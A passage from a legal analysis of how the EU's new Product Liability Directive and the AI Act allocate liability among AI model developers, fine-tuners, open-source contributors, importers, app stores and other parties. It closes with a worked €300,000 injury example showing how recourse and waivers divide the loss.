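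The licence terms matter too. The Commission accepts that open-source licences may contain proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant safety risk. A company that ignores such a restriction can hardly rely on the developer's consent. A clause under which the developer reviews and approves individual fine-tuned versions would suggest that the developer consented to those it approved.

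### Systems that keep learning and deployers who change nothing

Some AI systems keep learning while people use them. A fall detector in a care home, for example, might adapt to how residents move. The care home does not modify the detector merely by using it as intended, because the manufacturer designed it to learn. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that the learning causes while the software is within the manufacturer's control.

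If the learning amounts to a substantial modification, the detector becomes a new product when the change occurs. That date may be hard to identify if the detector changes a little every day. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodic checks of whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification.

Under the AI Act, the Commission regards a general-purpose model as the same model throughout its life as long as the original provider, or someone acting for it, continues to develop it. A major retraining by the developer can therefore create a new product under the directive without creating a new model under the AI Act.

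An organisation that uses an unaltered AI product, and does not brand it or supply it to others, is not an economic operator under the directive. If a warehouse's robot injures a visitor, the visitor can sue the robot's manufacturer under the directive, but can sue the warehouse only under other national law, for example for poor supervision. This remains true if the vendor updates the robot. In CERRE's example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system, and the customer does not become a manufacturer because the vendor made the change.

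### Guidelines still to come

The Commission's AI Office was to develop several sets of AI Act guidelines in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. By June, the Commission had published a draft on which systems are high-risk. CERRE reported that guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain (the companies that supply and adapt an AI system) were still in preparation. The guidelines on substantial modification had still not been published in July.

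CERRE made six recommendations for this work:

- Give companies practical criteria and examples for deciding when a change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- Explain when a wider use of a system becomes a change of purpose.
- Clarify the rules for general-purpose systems and for agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, where no assessed baseline exists.
- Define the boundary between testing, internal use and placing on the market.
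- Specify what information companies in the value chain must share.
- Align terms such as "safety component" across safety laws.

The recommendation on sharing information is especially relevant to liability. CERRE finds that the AI Act does not directly require a third party to tell the original provider that it has modified a system, so a manufacturer may first learn of a dangerous modification when a victim sues.

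CERRE warns that defining substantial modification too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. But Article 4(18) of the directive adopts the thresholds in safety law, so if the AI Act's threshold for high-risk systems excludes more updates, fewer of the companies making those updates will be liable to victims as manufacturers.

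## Who else in the supply chain can be sued, and who bears the loss in the end

A patient injured by a health app may find that the company behind it is bankrupt, or is based outside the EU and does not respond. Article 8 of the directive therefore makes other companies in the supply chain liable too. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) describes a cascade of five tiers, from manufacturers down to national compensation schemes. The patient can sue several defendants in the same case, including the app's manufacturer, the maker of a defective component and the importer of a foreign manufacturer's app. She does not have to exhaust one tier before trying the next. Fulfilment service providers, distributors and platforms are liable only if certain defendants higher in the cascade are absent from the EU.

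### Model developers and other component makers

If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer, provided that the component's integration was within the manufacturer's control. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) gives the example of an automated car that runs on a commercial AI model. If the model makes the car hit someone, the victim can sue both the carmaker and the model's developer.

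The victim still has to prove that the model was defective, which may be hard. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, argues that the tests of foreseeable use and public expectations do not suit a model that can be used for almost anything. Bertuzzi expects defects in applications to be easier to prove, because the AI Act sets stricter duties for applications than for models. A victim will therefore usually do best to start with the product's manufacturer, which is also liable for the model's defects, and to add the model's developer as a defendant to reach its assets and evidence.

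The position changes if someone adds the component outside the product manufacturer's control. Suppose a homeowner connects his heating system to another company's AI app without the heating company's consent, and the app overheats the boiler and starts a fire. The heating company is not liable for the app's defect, at least if control depends on consent. Under recital 36, the homeowner can still sue the app's developer, because the app is a product in its own right. He can also claim for the damage to the boiler, since the exclusion for products damaged by their own components covers only components added within the manufacturer's control.

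Wagner (2024), a legal scholar, instead reads the control requirement to mean that a component maker is liable only if it controlled the integration itself, so a service provider is not liable if others connect to its service without its consent. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 4(5), which defines control by reference to the product's manufacturer. It would also protect the app's developer in the heating case, contrary to recital 36. It makes more sense for a digital service that is not itself a product, because recital 36 gives the victim no claim against the provider of such a service.

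#### Defences for the model developer

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker avoids liability if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. The developer of a general chat model could use the design part if a carmaker connected the model to the brakes. It could use the instructions part if an app company ordered a version without medical warnings and the missing warnings caused the injury. An app company's standing prompt instructs the model rather than its maker, so it probably belongs to the app's design. The defence should fail if the model would also have been dangerous in a well-designed product.

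Bertuzzi mentions that a developer might also argue that the product's manufacturer caused the defect by substantially modifying the model. The developer would have to prove that the modification was outside its control, which is difficult while it still supplies updates.

The other argument is that a model's output is only information. In the *Krone* case, the Court of Justice held that wrong medical advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. Wagner would apply the same reasoning to a smartphone app that gives bad advice about edible mushrooms. Bertuzzi doubts that *Krone* settles the matter for AI models, because it concerned a newspaper rather than a component. The argument is weakest where the output controls a machine, as a steering command does, because no person decides whether to follow it.

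### Open-source models

A volunteer who publishes a model for anyone to use, change and share is not liable under the directive, because Article 2(2) excludes non-commercial open-source software. Under recital 14, contributing to such software or putting it on an open repository does not normally count as supplying it on the market, and non-profit organisations are presumed to supply it non-commercially unless the circumstances show otherwise.

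The exclusion ends when the supplier charges for the software, or asks for personal data and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Neither case quite fits a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service. But the free model is still part of the company's business, so the company probably remains liable. Wagner describes the exclusion as a privilege for a group of people rather than for a type of software. A business that sells a package of open-source programs is liable for the open-source parts as well as its own.

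Suppose a toy company builds a volunteer's free model into a talking doll, and a defect in the model makes the doll tell a child to drink cleaning fluid. Under recital 15, the parents can hold the toy company liable for the defect, but not the volunteer, who never placed a product on the market. The company can't recover the loss from the volunteer under the directive, because Article 14 allows recourse only against companies that are liable under Article 8. A contract claim is also unlikely to succeed, since open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties, so the company will probably bear the whole loss.

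### When the manufacturer is outside the EU

A victim can sue a foreign manufacturer under the directive, but may struggle to enforce the judgment abroad. Article 8(1)(c) therefore allows the victim to sue other parties as well whenever the maker of the product or component is established outside the EU.

An importer is whoever places a product from a non-EU country on the EU market. When a US developer sells access to its model directly to European customers over the internet, there is no separate importer. The definition does not require an importer to be established in the EU, so the developer is arguably its own importer, which gives the victim nobody new to sue. A European reseller or the developer's European subsidiary is an importer if it makes the first supply in the EU, though a subsidiary that shares the developer's name is probably a manufacturer already. A business that buys access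 only for its own staff is not an importer, because it does not supply the model to anyone.

The authorised representative may matter more for AI because the AI Act requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems and of most general-purpose models to appoint one in the EU. These representatives appear to meet the directive's definition, which covers anyone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to perform specified tasks. Recital 37 refers to representatives appointed under EU legislation, such as product safety law.

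A representative may only keep documents and answer regulators' questions, but the directive does not limit its liability to the tasks in its mandate. A small compliance firm could thus owe compensation for an injury caused by a model it has never tested. Such a firm would be sensible to insist on insurance and on an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover its losses. Because Article 8 refers to the representative "of the manufacturer", a claimant could even argue that the firm is liable for the developer's other products, though a court should probably confine liability to the products that the mandate covers.

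If a product has no importer or authorised representative established in the EU, the victim can sue a fulfilment service provider, which is a business that offers at least two of four services (warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching) for goods it does not own. Postal, parcel and freight services do not count. If a manufacturer outside the EU sells AI cameras directly to consumers and a warehouse near Rotterdam stores and dispatches them, the warehouse operator may be the only defendant within reach. Wagner calls liability "truly strict" for such firms because they have nothing to do with the defect.

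Fulfilment service providers hardly matter for pure software, because nobody packs or posts a download, and a cloud server counts as a warehouse only on a very loose reading of the word.

### Distributors, app stores and model repositories

A distributor, such as a shop, is liable only if the victim cannot identify a manufacturer, importer or other Article 8(1) defendant established in the EU. The victim must first ask the distributor to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied it with the product. If the distributor does neither within one month, it becomes liable. A shop that names its wholesaler in time is not liable on this ground, and the victim can then ask the wholesaler the same question.

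Article 8(4) extends this rule to online platforms on which consumers conclude contracts with traders. The extension applies only if the platform meets the condition in Article 6(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. According to recital 38, a platform meets this condition when it presents the product, or otherwise enables the sale, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the product comes from the platform or from a trader under its authority or control. A platform that is itself the importer or distributor is liable in that role, whatever consumers believe.

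Suppose a consumer downloads a defective health app from an app store. If the store sells the app, it is a distributor. If it only brokers the contract, its liability depends on how it presents the sale. The store is less likely to be liable if the listing prominently names an independent developer as the seller than if the purchase carries the store's brand and the developer's name appears only in small print. If the presentation meets the condition for liability and the developer is a US company without an importer or representative in the EU, the store may have nobody to name when the victim asks. It can reduce this risk by requiring every developer to provide an EU contact before it lists their app.

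A model repository, a website from which people download AI models, is less exposed to liability. Many of its users are developers rather than consumers, many uploaders are not traders, and each model's page usually shows who made it. Someone who downloads a volunteer's model there can rarely meet the conditions of Article 8(4). But a repository that runs other companies' models on its own servers for paying customers may be a distributor, or even a manufacturer if it builds a model into its own product.

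### How the companies divide the loss

Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable under Article 12, so the victim can demand the whole sum from any of them, though she can collect it only once. Under Article 13, a company cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw in the product, contributed to the damage. The victim's own fault can reduce her compensation, for example if she negligently failed to install a safety update. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude liability towards her.

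A company that has paid compensation can claim against the other liable companies under Article 14, but national law determines how much it recovers. Under section 15 of the German bill, each company's share depends on the circumstances, above all on how far it caused the damage.

The comparative tests that Hacker and Holweg recommend can also help settle these shares. If only the modified version produces the harmful output, the company that modified it should bear the loss. If the original does so too, its developer should contribute or pay. They also propose a voluntary repository of original models, so a reference copy still exists when the dispute begins.

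Without such a copy, a small app company may have trouble recovering anything. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions help people claiming compensation for their damage, but probably not a company that wants its money back from a supplier. Bertuzzi warns that small businesses may end up paying for defects that a large firm upstream caused.

#### Who can obtain a waiver

Companies can also agree on recourse in advance. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product loses its right of recourse against that firm if:

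- the software firm was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market; and
- the manufacturer agreed by contract to waive the right.

A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. The staff and finances of linked and partner companies count towards these limits, so a ten-person laboratory owned by a technology group does not qualify. A start-up that qualifies when it releases a component keeps the protection for that component even if it later outgrows the limits.

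The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* lists an exemption for micro and small software makers among the changes proposed during the legislative process. The final law exempts them only in part, because they remain liable to the victim.

It is disputed whether a large model developer can obtain the same waiver through its licence terms. Bertuzzi thinks AI companies could ask their customers for one, and that this might become the industry standard. The directive's wording gives this view some support, because Article 15 prohibits exclusions only "in relation to the injured person" and Article 14 leaves recourse to national law. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the Commission's original proposal also left national rules on recourse untouched. The German bill's section on recourse has no special clause for small software firms, and section 18 protects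 only the victim from unfavourable agreements.

The argument against letting larger companies obtain waivers is that legislators, by allowing waivers for small firms in Article 12(2), implied that others may not have them. If every company could obtain one, the size limit would have little purpose. Recital 54 justifies the rule by the need to support innovation at small software firms, a reason that does not apply to a developer worth billions.

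The permissive view, that large firms can obtain waivers too, seems stronger. Article 12(2) would still have a purpose, because it guarantees that a small firm's waiver is valid in every member state, even where national law would otherwise strike it down. A large developer has no such guarantee. German courts, for instance, can refuse to enforce unfair standard terms between businesses, and they might well refuse to enforce a waiver that an app company had to accept unread.

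A waiver also protects a developer less than an indemnity does. It prevents the customer from recovering from the developer any compensation it has paid the victim, but it does not reimburse a developer whom the victim sues directly. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter told Bertuzzi that developers may want to negotiate indemnities and consider buying insurance for the remaining risk.

### A €300,000 injury

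A US developer licenses a general-purpose model commercially. A German firm with 20 employees fine-tunes it for physiotherapy, changing it enough to count as a manufacturer, and sells the result to a German app company. The app company's AI exercise coach tells a patient to do jumping exercises two weeks after knee surgery, and her losses come to €300,000. Tests show that the original model sometimes ignored the date of an operation, and that the fine-tuning made this much more common. The app company released the coach without testing it.

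If the court finds both the original and the fine-tuned model defective, the patient can recover the full €300,000 from any of the three companies. If the US developer has an EU representative under the AI Act, the patient can probably sue the representative for the same sum.

Suppose the court attributes 30% of the damage to the developer, 50% to the fine-tuning firm and 20% to the app company. If the patient collects the full €300,000 from the app company, that company can recover €90,000 from the developer and €150,000 from the fine-tuning firm, and bears the remaining €60,000 itself. The table shows how the final loss changes. Its insolvency figures follow the general rule in the German Civil Code that the remaining debtors cover a missing share between them, here in proportion to their own shares.

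| Situation | US developer | Fine-tuning firm | App company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiver, all solvent | €90,000 | €150,000 | €60,000 |
| Fine-tuning firm has a waiver; patient sues the app company | €90,000 | €0 | €210,000 |
| Fine-tuning firm has a waiver; patient sues the fine-tuning firm | €90,000 | €150,000 | €60,000 |
| No waiver, fine-tuning firm insolvent | €180,000 | €0 | €120,000 |
| No waiver, app company insolvent | €112,500 | €187,500 | €0 |

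The waiver saves the fine-tuning firm €150,000 if the patient sues the app company, but nothing if she sues the firm itself. The firm could protect itself in the second case with an indemnity from the app company. If she sues the US developer, the developer should still be able to recover €150,000 from the fine-tuning firm, because it never agreed to the waiver.

If the original model was sound and the fine-tuning alone made it dangerous, the developer would owe nothing. The app company would still owe the patient €300,000, and it could not recover any of that if the fine-tuning firm was protected by a waiver or had no assets.

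One company's insolvency makes no difference to the patient as long as another liable company can pay. If none can, Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate her from a national scheme for the sector concerned, preferably one not funded with public money. It does not require them to have such a scheme, so she may receive nothing.
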